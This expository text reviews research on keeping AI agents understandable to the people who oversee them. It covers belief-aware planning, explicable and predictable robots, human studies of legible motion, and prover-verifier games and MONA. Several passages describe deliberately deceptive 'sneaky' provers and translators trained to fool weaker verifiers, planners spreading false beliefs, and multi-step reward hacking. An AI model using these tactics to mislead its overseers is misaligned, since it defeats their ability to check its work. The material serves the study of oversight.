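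Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible strategies by hand. They suggest that a robot could instead imagine many goals a person might have, work out a strategy for each, and estimate the resulting rewards. The robot would need to know what the person can observe, and the proposal assumes that people and robots have equivalent actions. People also forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions, and standard models of belief don't account for this. The paper suggests that one could ask a language model what someone would believe in a given situation.

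The reward also contains no direct penalty for causing a false belief. A false belief reduces the robot's reward only if it lowers the reward the person can expect, and one that raises the person's expected reward benefits the robot. In the hospital example, suppose the designers include only the pharmacists' routine tasks, such as dispensing medicines. The opaque ordering rule does not make those tasks harder, so the agent can adopt it without losing reward. The loss of understanding would reduce the agent's reward only if the designers had thought to include the task of catching mistaken orders.

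### Plans that leave people with true beliefs

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, address this limit by representing beliefs explicitly. Their planner must achieve a goal, and it also satisfies a list of preferences about beliefs as far as it can. One type of preference is that a particular agent correctly believes a particular fact. The planner can generate such a preference for every agent and every fact, so designers do not have to predict which beliefs will matter.

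The researchers tested the planner on two puzzles about secrets. In the Corridor puzzle, an agent who knows a secret walks around making announcements, and anyone nearby believes them. In the Grapevine puzzle, every agent has a secret and can make announcements, but agents reject anything that contradicts what they already believe.

With five other agents in the corridor, the plan grew from 5 steps to 8 when the planner tried to spread true beliefs, and it satisfied 4 of 5 preferences. In the largest Grapevine puzzle, the plan grew from 7 steps to 32 and satisfied 60 of 64 preferences. The paper does not report how many true beliefs the shorter plans produced, so the gain is unclear. The added steps are also not the minimum needed to spread true beliefs, because the best plan is defined by how many preferences it satisfies, regardless of its length. A designer who cared about time could accept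 a shorter plan that left a few agents misinformed.

The announcements in both puzzles can be false, and the planner will also spread misconceptions if its preferences call for them. In the largest Grapevine puzzle, it found a 27-step plan that satisfied 52 of the 64 preferences for false beliefs.

### What explicable plans cost

The agents described so far protect what people know about the world. Researchers in explicable planning instead try to make an agent's behaviour match what people expect. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but the people in the room would not expect it.

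Zhang and colleagues have the robot minimize plan cost plus a weight times the distance described earlier. They assume that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a larger task, and they train a statistical model on plans people have labelled this way rather than trying to write down what people expect. Explicability is the share of actions to which people can assign a task. Predictability depends on how often people correctly anticipate the next task.

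In one example, a rover has to store a resource and observe two locations. It drives to a resource and picks it up, and an observer labels both actions "collect". The observer expects the rover to go to the storage area next, but it drives elsewhere. The observer is surprised but can still explain this as a trip to observe something. Then the rover turns back for no apparent reason, and the observer leaves that action unlabelled. So far, three of the four actions have a label, which gives an explicability of 0.75. The unexpected trip does not reduce explicability, because an explanation the observer thinks of afterwards counts as much as one they had in advance.

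Kulkarni and colleagues tested their distance-based version of explicable planning on a simulated car and a delivery robot. To model expectations about the car, they asked 20 licensed drivers how it should behave. All 20 said it should signal before changing lanes, but they disagreed about whether it should also signal whenever it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, so the researchers left that rule out of the model. Their statistical model of people's explicability scores accounted for about 90% of the variation for the car and about 75% for the delivery robot.

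The researchers then compared the most explicable plans with the most efficient ones on new problems. Ten people rated the car's plans, and on average they found the explicable plan easier to make sense of in all 13 problems. In 6 of those problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient. For example, a car that signals before moving over, rather than after, performs the same actions in a more explicable order. In the other 7, the explicable plan was less efficient.

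The delivery robot's explicable plan had a higher cost than its lowest-cost plan in all 8 test problems. The lowest-cost plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people gave higher scores to plans in which the robot made separate trips. They probably did so partly because the drink might spill on the device, and not only because the shared tray was surprising. The model of people's expectations gave risky actions a higher cost, so the extra trips improved safety as well as explicability. We can't tell from the experiment how much people would have valued separate trips without the danger of a spill.

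The search algorithm that Kulkarni and colleagues used limits the loss from acting as expected, much as a minimum task value would. It discards every plan whose cost exceeds a chosen limit and searches for the most explicable plan among the rest. Suppose that a single trip costs 10, separate trips cost 16 and the limit is 12. The robot gives up at most 2 units, but it cannot make separate trips, however strange its remaining options look. The limit therefore does not ensure that people will understand the robot's plan. In their tests, the researchers set the limit high so that the search could reach the most explicable plans.

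The search also takes a lot of computation. Because explicability can rise as well as fall during a plan, the algorithm cannot stop at the first solution and continues until it has found every plan without loops within the cost limit. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences before the algorithm rules any out.

If a robot explains itself instead, how much it has to explain depends on what people expect of it. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a user has an inaccurate map of the area a robot must cross. One message can convince the user that the robot's route will work, but a user who expects the best route must also learn that a seemingly better one is blocked.

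Most of these methods also assume that people's expectations stay the same while they watch. The planner in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) instead starts with a probability distribution over what the person believes about the robot and lets those beliefs change during the plan.

### Training agents to be easy to predict

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* avoids modelling people altogether. Its agents maximize their ordinary reward minus a penalty for behaviour that is statistically hard to predict:

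$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]-k\,\bar h$$

The first term is the discounted task reward, $\bar h$ is the entropy rate and *k* is the weight of the penalty. The entropy rate is hard to use in training because it depends on the agent's whole policy, so the researchers replace it with a score for each action, based on how uncertain the next state is. An action with only one possible result scores 0, while one with two possible results, with probabilities of 65% and 35%, scores about 0.65 nats. They prove that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state and minimizes the average of these scores, it also minimizes the true entropy rate.

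The agent does not start with these probabilities, so it trains a second model to predict what will happen next. This model stands in for the observer and learns from the agent's own experience. In a world without randomness, every action scores 0, so the penalty does not affect the agent's choices.

The table shows results from tests of the method on simulated walking robots. It gives each robot's average task reward, with its entropy rate in brackets. Lower entropy rates mean more predictable movement, and the rates can be negative here because the robots' positions and speeds vary continuously.

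| Robot | No penalty | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,414 (−0.16) | 2,279 (−0.20) | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,212 (−1.98) |
| Ant | 3,014 (0.52) | 3,185 (0.27) | 2,634 (−0.41) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 1,218 (−6.44) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,116 (0.27) | 5,342 (0.11) | 5,687 (−0.37) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

A small penalty made all three robots more predictable with little or no loss of reward. The apparent gains in reward are well within the variation between runs, which was more than 1,000 points for every robot. At the largest penalty, the loss of reward varied widely even within this set of tests, from 14% for HalfCheetah to 60% for Ant and 61% for Walker.

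The entropy rate is the average logarithm of the squared prediction error, so Ant's drop from 0.52 to −6.44 means the typical squared error became about 1,000 times smaller. But Ant may have become predictable partly by doing less. Its episodes lengthened from 808 steps to 986, while its reward per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.2.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation. With *k* = 0.5, the car slowed down by about 10% and stopped overtaking. Its total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0 because its episodes lasted longer, but its reward per step fell by about 8%. Whether the penalty made the car less capable depends on whether the designers wanted it to drive for longer or to drive faster.

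One test uses a small grid with moving obstacles. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, or 0.95 if it first turns the obstacles off with a switch. Agents trained without the penalty tried to steer around the obstacles, while those trained with it consistently turned them off because the obstacles' movements made the future harder to predict. Turning off the obstacles is a simulated version of the weather-control example, and an impact penalty would probably discourage it.

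The researchers do not claim that low entropy is desirable in every application, and they note that it may prevent agents from learning the best behaviour. They also leave open how the method would work when an agent can see only part of its surroundings.

### From small simulations to capable agents

In the kitchen, the robot acts once and then the person acts once, so the experiments cannot detect a gradual loss of understanding. The person also has a definite task with a numerical reward, so the robot can calculate how much a false belief would reduce that reward. Nobody could assign such a number to the ability to judge whether a hospital or an economy is heading in the right direction.

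The simulated tasks are also so simple that the plan people expect is usually almost as good as the best one. A robot loses 4 units by putting the dishes back because the familiar place is only a few steps away. These experiments don't show how fast the loss from acting as expected would grow as agents became able to find better plans than people can. Walker's losses suggest that even a simple robot can lose a lot if the penalty is heavy enough.

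Weak agents are also poor tests of whether the safeguards would withstand deliberate exploitation. The kitchen robot cannot speak, so it cannot lie to the person about where the dishes are. The planner spread misconceptions only because the researchers instructed it to. A more serious test would use an agent that discovered for itself that giving a person a false belief would raise its reward, but that agent would need a wider choice of actions and a better model of people than any of these robots had.

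Larger problems would also make the calculations harder. In the planner for true beliefs, each further level of belief about belief, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks, multiplies the number of possible statements by up to twice the number of agents, or up to 16 with eight agents. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly in this respect, but they think many useful preferences need only one or two levels.

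The guarantees for the entropy penalty also weaken as the number of possible states, *N*, grows. If the agent's predictive model has a maximum error of ε, the error in the estimated entropy rate is at most ε log *N* − ε log ε. For an ε of 0.01, this bound is 0.12 nats with 1,000 states and 2.3 nats with 10¹⁰⁰ states. The larger bound is nearly as large as Walker's improvement under the heaviest penalty.

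None of the kitchen, car or walking-robot experiments combined a surprise penalty with a separate impact penalty, so they do not show how the two would interact. They also rely heavily on simulated observers. The person in the kitchen follows a strategy that the researchers wrote, and the observer of the walking robots is a neural network that predicts their next position. An agent can do well with either observer without becoming easier for a real person to understand.

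## Experiments with people watching robots

To calculate a surprise penalty, designers have to assume what people expect, and those assumptions may be wrong. Robotics researchers have tested such assumptions by showing volunteers videos and diagrams of robots, and by having volunteers work or walk beside real ones.

### Predictable and legible reaching

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether their formulas for predictability and legibility agreed with people's reactions. They made videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects close together: a simulated dot (the "point robot"), a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human. Each character had one path designed to be predictable, which went fairly directly to the object, and one designed to be legible, which curved away from the other object. HERB's predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while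 its legible path scored 0.42 and 0.67. To remove other clues, the researchers slowed the videos down, gave HERB the same timing and finger movements on both paths, and cropped out the human's head to hide the eyes.

They recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants who knew the goal imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Those who did not know the goal stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

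On average, people responded to the paths as the formulas predicted. The predictable paths matched their expectations better, by 0.8 points on the 7-point scale. In the guessing task, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guesses at random times. Both differences were statistically significant, but people varied so much that the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either measure. The score a formula gives a path is therefore a poor guide to how a particular person will react to it.

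The results also differed between characters. The predictable path clearly matched expectations better for the point robot. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the human character, although their printed p-value of 0.28 would not be significant and may be a misprint. The human character's legible path helped viewers less than the robots' did. Viewers usually guessed correctly but took longer to commit to a guess, perhaps because even slightly odd movements by a person make people less confident.

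For HERB, the legible path matched expectations at least as well as the "predictable" one. Some participants had drawn straight lines and others had drawn curves much like the legible path. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people, all nontechnical, how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle. All five imagined different motions. Two expected the hand to come in from the right because of the other object. One of them thought the hand looked big enough to knock it over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight lines. Of the last two, one thought it would grasp the bottle from above and the other thought it would push against the other object for support.

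The formula failed because it accounted only for a preference for short, smooth paths, and these people also had ideas about HERB's body and abilities. A surprise penalty based on the same formula would have been about 0.36 bits higher for HERB's curved path than for the direct one, though people found the curved path no more surprising. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the individual observer. That is difficult if a whole department watches the same agent, since the pharmacists in the hospital example might expect five different things even if they have equal expertise.

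A robot could learn from demonstrations what an observer expects, or people could get used to how the robot moves. In early tests, Dragan and Srinivasa found that practice helped people anticipate motion that followed the researchers' standard cost function. They also found that practice had severe limitations, especially when the robot followed a less natural cost function. If the same is true of plans, people may find it hardest to learn what to expect from agents whose reasoning is least like their own.

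### How a clear signal becomes confusing

The legibility formula rewards a robot for detours that take it further from the wrong goal than from the right one. With the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used, exaggerating the detour further always raises the score.

Suppose every 10 centimetres of sideways movement multiplies the odds on the right goal by *e* (about 2.72), starting from even odds. A detour of 20 centimetres gives the right goal a probability of 0.88, 50 centimetres gives 0.993, and a metre gives 0.99995. Each extension improves the score a little, so no finite detour is best. The extra cost grows with the square of the detour, so a one-metre detour adds 25 times as much as a 20-centimetre one, and the path becomes arbitrarily unpredictable as it lengthens.

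The remedy was to maximize legibility only among paths whose cost, *C*, stays below a limit β:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{Legibility}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le \beta$$

When the path reaches the limit, the method improves legibility minus a multiple of *C*. Since *C* measures how unexpected a path is, the limit acts like a surprise penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. Dragan explains in her thesis that limiting *C* also limits the probability an observer can assign to the robot doing "something else".

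*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) first reported the experiment on this limit. The researchers made seven videos of the point robot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path, and the other six showed the most legible paths they could find with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, of whom 297 gave usable answers. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal.

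The limit accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times as much as the choice of path had in the earlier study. All the paths with a β of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40. The researchers had expected scores to fall when β was very large, but the scores stopped rising without falling significantly.

At the largest limit, viewers tended either to guess almost immediately or to wait until the end, when the robot's arrival made the goal obvious, so their scores contained little information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the entire first half of a video, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Accuracy and confidence were both higher at a β of 40 than on the predictable path or at 320. The p-value printed for the difference in confidence, 0.45, does not fit the reported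 test statistic and is probably another misprint, but the overall comparison of the three paths was significant (p = 0.03). People were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal when β was 320 than when it was 40 (p < 0.001).

A moderate departure from the expected path therefore helped people understand the robot, and a strict surprise penalty would have prevented that departure. The follow-up also shows that results depend heavily on when researchers measure understanding. A test that lets people answer whenever they feel ready can miss a part of the plan that confuses them.

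### Observers who suspect another explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues asked directly about the possibility that a robot was doing something unknown. They showed people a map based on their example of the office robot that delivers coffee or mail, with the robot's first few steps marked. They said the robot might have other tasks, and drew a plant and a rubbish bin on the map without explaining them.

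One group saw the robot take a detour that put the mail out of reach, which the older legibility formula treats as a clear sign that its goal is coffee. But 27 of the 30 people whose answers the researchers kept said the robot's goal was neither coffee nor mail. Another group saw the robot take the expected path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 correctly named coffee as the goal.

The result is strong for such small groups, and it is consistent with the "neither goal" answers in the test of the limit. But the researchers had encouraged doubt by mentioning other tasks, and each path led toward an unexplained object. Some people may have thought the robot was going to empty the bin, which is a definite explanation. The experiment shows that people readily look beyond the listed goals, but it does not distinguish those who found another explanation from those who had none.

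A further experiment tested whether people find a robot's path more surprising when it has two possible explanations instead of one. On one map, the robot's first steps were equally suitable for fetching coffee or mail, while on the other they were suitable only for coffee. In the researchers' model, the ordinary explanations together had a probability of about 0.99 on both maps, so people should have been equally unsurprised by both paths. Average surprise on a 7-point scale was 2.2 among the 32 people who saw the ambiguous path and 1.9 among the 31 who saw the clear one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), as the model predicted, although groups of this size could easily miss a modest effect. If the prediction is right, people can be unsurprised by an agent without knowing which goal it is pursuing, and a surprise penalty would be about the same for both paths.

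### Working alongside a robot

Robots may seem easier to interpret in online studies than they are in person. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) compared an online survey with a real-world experiment in which a robot signalled messages such as an error or a request for attention. On average, people interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online and only 35% in the real world. The messages were not motion paths, so the gap may be a different size in the reaching studies, but it is a reason to seek evidence from people in the same room as the robot.

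In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients from bins of the matching colour. The sooner people could tell which cup the robot wanted, the sooner they could start. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but took no account of the observer. The researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths, so the comparison tests a bad case of functional motion rather than its average performance.

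The main test used an order for which the cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and they took longest with functional motion. Legible motion helped 17 of the 18 participants. When the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well, since even a direct path made the goal clear.

Much of the time saved disappeared during the rest of the task. Some people started early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check that they had guessed correctly. The total time was still shorter on average with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion overall. They did not feel any safer with it than with predictable motion.

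Participants' accounts of what they had expected were unreliable. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, and some called the direct path inefficient or wrongly recalled that it had first gone towards another cup. Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants had decided afterwards that they had expected the motion they found easiest to work with. To test this, they asked 16 people online, who did not have to work out the robot's goal, to think about the motion they expected before watching both versions. About 70% said the predictable motion better matched what they had expected.

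Designers who train an observer model on people's ratings could have the same problem. If they ask pharmacists after a month whether the agent's orders were surprising, they may learn mainly whether the orders were convenient. An opaque rule that never caused trouble might look well understood. Asking the pharmacists to predict the orders beforehand would avoid this.

People also invented reasons for the functional motion, which came from a planning method that searches partly at random. Participants said that the robot seemed to be searching for a cup, had its own agenda or had tricked them. One participant preferred this program to the other two. People can therefore think of a false explanation even when the motion was not planned to suggest one. This supports the earlier objection that having an explanation is not the same as understanding.

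### Correcting a robot and walking past one

Knowing a robot's goal would do more for safety if it helped people catch mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm and redirect it. The robot was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of the attempts, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading.

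The researchers expected legible motion to make people better at judging when to step in, but they found no significant effect. With only 10 people in each of the six combinations, they could have missed a real effect. The kind of mistake may also matter, because in half of the planned failures the arm was heading for a spot near the correct hole, and a path that distinguishes one hole from another may not reveal a near miss.

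Wang and colleagues did find that the robot's competence affected people's judgement, reporting that people failed to correct 11% of the less competent robot's mistakes but only 3% of the more competent one's. These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. If the less competent robot was going to fail in 75% of attempts and people missed 11% of those failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone should have been failures, but Wang and colleagues report 4%. The numbers would fit much better if the two robots' labels had been swapped, which would mean that people missed a larger share of the more competent robot's mistakes. Until someone resolves this, the result is weak evidence about which robot's mistakes people are more likely to miss.

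Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. One version of the robot made its destination as clear as possible by heading straight for the end of the corridor, which was also its most predictable path. Other versions signalled which side they would pass on. One kept to a side chosen at random in advance, and two chose the side according to how the person was walking.

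The version that signalled its destination had the worst average results. People changed speed more abruptly around it and rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9, compared with 5.7 and 5.8 for the two versions that adapted to them. The version with the fixed passing side got 5.1, the same as a robot that sent no deliberate signal. Participants complained that the robot showing its destination ignored where they were. They already knew where it was going and needed to know how it would get past them. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit.

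The pharmacists are in a similar position because they already know the goal. A penalty based on the legibility of the final goal would have favoured the robot that people found most awkward to pass. Designers would first have to find out what people need to know to do their part, and then measure whether people can learn it from the agent's behaviour.

### Simple goals and visible outcomes

The experiments reasonably support the idea that a robot can help people recognize a simple goal within seconds by moderately exaggerating its path. They give much less support for using the same measures to keep a long plan understandable. A viewer choosing between two equally likely goals is missing only one bit of information, while someone following a 100-step plan has to keep track of many choices and how they affect one another. Even if that person predicted each step correctly 95% of the time,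 and the mistakes were independent, they would foresee the whole plan less than 1% of the time. Dragan also notes that as scenes become more complex, optimizing for legibility starts to have little advantage over being predictable, and that people's expectations change over time.

The observers could also have done the robots' jobs themselves. Anyone who can reach for a bottle or match a red shape to a red hole can imagine a good way of doing it, so an unexpected movement is unlikely to be an improvement. People observing an agent more capable than themselves, as in the example of Deep Blue, would have to decide whether an unexpected step was a mistake or a better idea than their own. None of these tasks required that judgement. The supervisors of the robot arm came closest to making it, but they knew the correct answer to every problem in advance.

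People in the reaching studies also found out if they had misunderstood the robot, because it eventually reached one of the objects. The pharmacists might never find out, because a delivery can arrive on time even if the rule behind it will cause a shortage in six months. If the shortage comes, they may not be able to trace it to the rule.

To test this kind of understanding, researchers could have pharmacists work with an opaque ordering rule for several months, then plant errors in some of its orders and see how many the pharmacists catch. A comparison group would do the same with a rule chosen under a surprise penalty. Some of the errors would need to have delayed effects, since people can notice an empty shelf without understanding the ordering rule.

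## Training experiments that reward what a weaker overseer can evaluate

Recognizing a robot's goal only partly helps people judge whether its work is right. To make such judgements easier, researchers have trained AI systems, mostly language models, with rewards that depend on what a weaker overseer can evaluate. An overseer is an observer whose judgement helps determine the agent's reward. The overseer checks a finished answer in a prover-verifier game, while in myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) it judges each step without waiting to see the outcome. Neither method subtracts a separate penalty, but both give an agent less reward for work the overseer cannot evaluate. Their results therefore give some idea of how much a penalty on such work would reduce capability.

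### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, defined what it means for a model's answers to be checkable. They also call this property legibility, though it has little to do with revealing a goal, as in robotics. A prover is a model that writes a solution to a problem. A verifier is a weaker model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the solution is correct. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold for every problem *x*:

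$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \pi' \in \mathcal{H}$$

Here π is the prover, *v* is the verifier's score, and *c* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Completeness means the prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts the solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover in the family $\mathcal{H}$ could write. The family contains models of the same size and design as π, because the verifier must reject even the most misleading solution such a model could write.

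A verifier can't meet both conditions by accepting everything, which fails soundness, or by rejecting everything, which fails completeness. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for provers that usually convince the verifier with correct solutions, and for verifiers that are hard to fool with a limited set of attacks. Because *c* depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

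### The prover-verifier game

The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the experiment the researchers describe most fully, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. They trained the two models on separate halves of the problems.

Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. In practice, the scores can be any number. If one solution scores 2 points more than another, the verifier assigns an 88% probability to it being the better one. In the first round, all the solutions come from the initial prover.

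The prover then trains against that verifier. A single model plays two roles, set by its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it. To calculate the reward, the researchers take a batch of solutions to one problem and subtract the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference, which is made negative if the solution's correctness doesn't suit the prover's role. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

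| Solution | Verifier's score relative to average | Reward for the helpful prover | Reward for the sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right but hard to follow | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover receives no more reward for a correct answer that the verifier cannot follow than for a plainly wrong one. This makes its solutions clearer, but it also removes any incentive to use an effective method that the verifier cannot follow.

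At the end of the round, the prover's new solutions from both roles are added to the verifier's training examples, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Both models then restart from their original weights. The next verifier differs from the last only because it has trained on the errors that fooled its predecessor.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealized version of this game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as possible, the outcome is an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, which real language models cannot do. Training is also not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

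The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, using three rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation. Against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

The method worked for verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the prover's size. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that checking may be impossible for a verifier that is too limited. That would be a serious problem for overseeing agents far more capable than people, because a human overseer, such as a pharmacist, cannot be scaled up. A verifier as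 large as the prover also failed to become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself.

### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then showed human contractors solutions from different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each one was valid, not just whether its final answer was right.

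The human evaluators could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones when the solutions came from the initial model. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful. Length may explain some of the decline, because people with only 45 seconds may not finish a long solution that they could have understood with more time.

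By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the initial model, even though the prover now solved many more problems. The researchers were surprised that training the prover to satisfy a small language model also made its solutions easier for people to check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy at just 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, and it means the checkable model made twice as many mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues thought the result might be too pessimistic, because they had required the prover to reason and present its proof in the same text.

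In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, human contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions correctly less often in later rounds of training. If the result holds up, the verifier was learning to catch errors that people were missing more often. That would make sense, since the verifier was trained on the latest errors and the contractors were not. For a penalty meant to protect people's judgement, the verifier's improvement would then be a misleading measure of how well people can spot errors.

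The game also relies on knowing the right answers. In one variation, the researchers rewarded a single prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. They trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added its solutions to the verifier's examples and started again. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This result also comes from a flawed pilot study, but it supports the earlier concern that an agent could score well with plans that merely looked sound.

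### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in its own way and a second could rewrite the solution as a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to be correct, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier. They also changed the definition of completeness so that it still requires the verifier to accept correct solutions but no longer requires the model to solve every problem. Under this definition, a model that is often wrong can still be checkable if the verifier can tell which of its answers to accept.

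The translator has two roles, like the prover in the original game. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer and argue for it convincingly. The sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the right answer so it can avoid it. As before, each new verifier learns from translations from earlier rounds.

The experiment used small models released in 2023 and 2024. Llama-2-7b-chat was both the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B was the verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems from an enlarged set of grade-school mathematics questions, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

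| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation almost eliminated the tax. The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one test problem, whereas the ordinary game lost nearly 35 percentage points. The comparison favours the translator, though, because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the tax. If so, letting the prover think first might recover much of the loss.

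They did not test the translations on people. They observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more training to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. A smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, produced only limited improvements in readability. The experiment shows that an explanation can be added without changing the answer, but the evidence that people can check the explanation still comes from the earlier study.

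The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the faithful translator must keep and defend those wrong answers. In these cases, according to the proof in the paper's appendix, both translators are trying to trick the verifier. The reward used in training does little to prevent this. A translation that is less convincing than average gets −2, while a more convincing one that defends a wrong answer loses only its relative score, which is at most about 1.7 in a batch of four. The translator therefore always scores higher with an above-average argument than with a below-average one, even for a wrong answer, and people would depend entirely on the verifier or their own judgement to notice the mistake.

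A translation counts as "faithful" here as long as it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps in between are different. By this measure, 99.8% of the translations in a test set were faithful. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explaining how a model reasoned and giving people a solution they can verify. In mathematics, a valid proof establishes the answer however the solver found it, so replacing the solver's reasoning with a verifiable solution does little harm.

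It matters more for an agent that people have to supervise over time. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent requests 340 boxes of a drug, and a translator explains that the hospital used 300 last month and expects a busy holiday. Both facts may be true, and the pharmacists may conclude that 340 is sensible. But if the agent chose that number by weighing thousands of other variables, the pharmacists still cannot predict next month's order or tell when the agent's method has started to go wrong. Translation can help people check one answer without teaching them how the agent will choose the next one. The test suggested earlier, in which pharmacists predict orders they have not seen, would reveal this gap.

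### Rewarding a step for its expected usefulness

Checking a finished answer also comes too late if an agent does damage while it works. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In the multi-step kind, at least two of the agent's steps work only in combination, so each may look harmless by itself.

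Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

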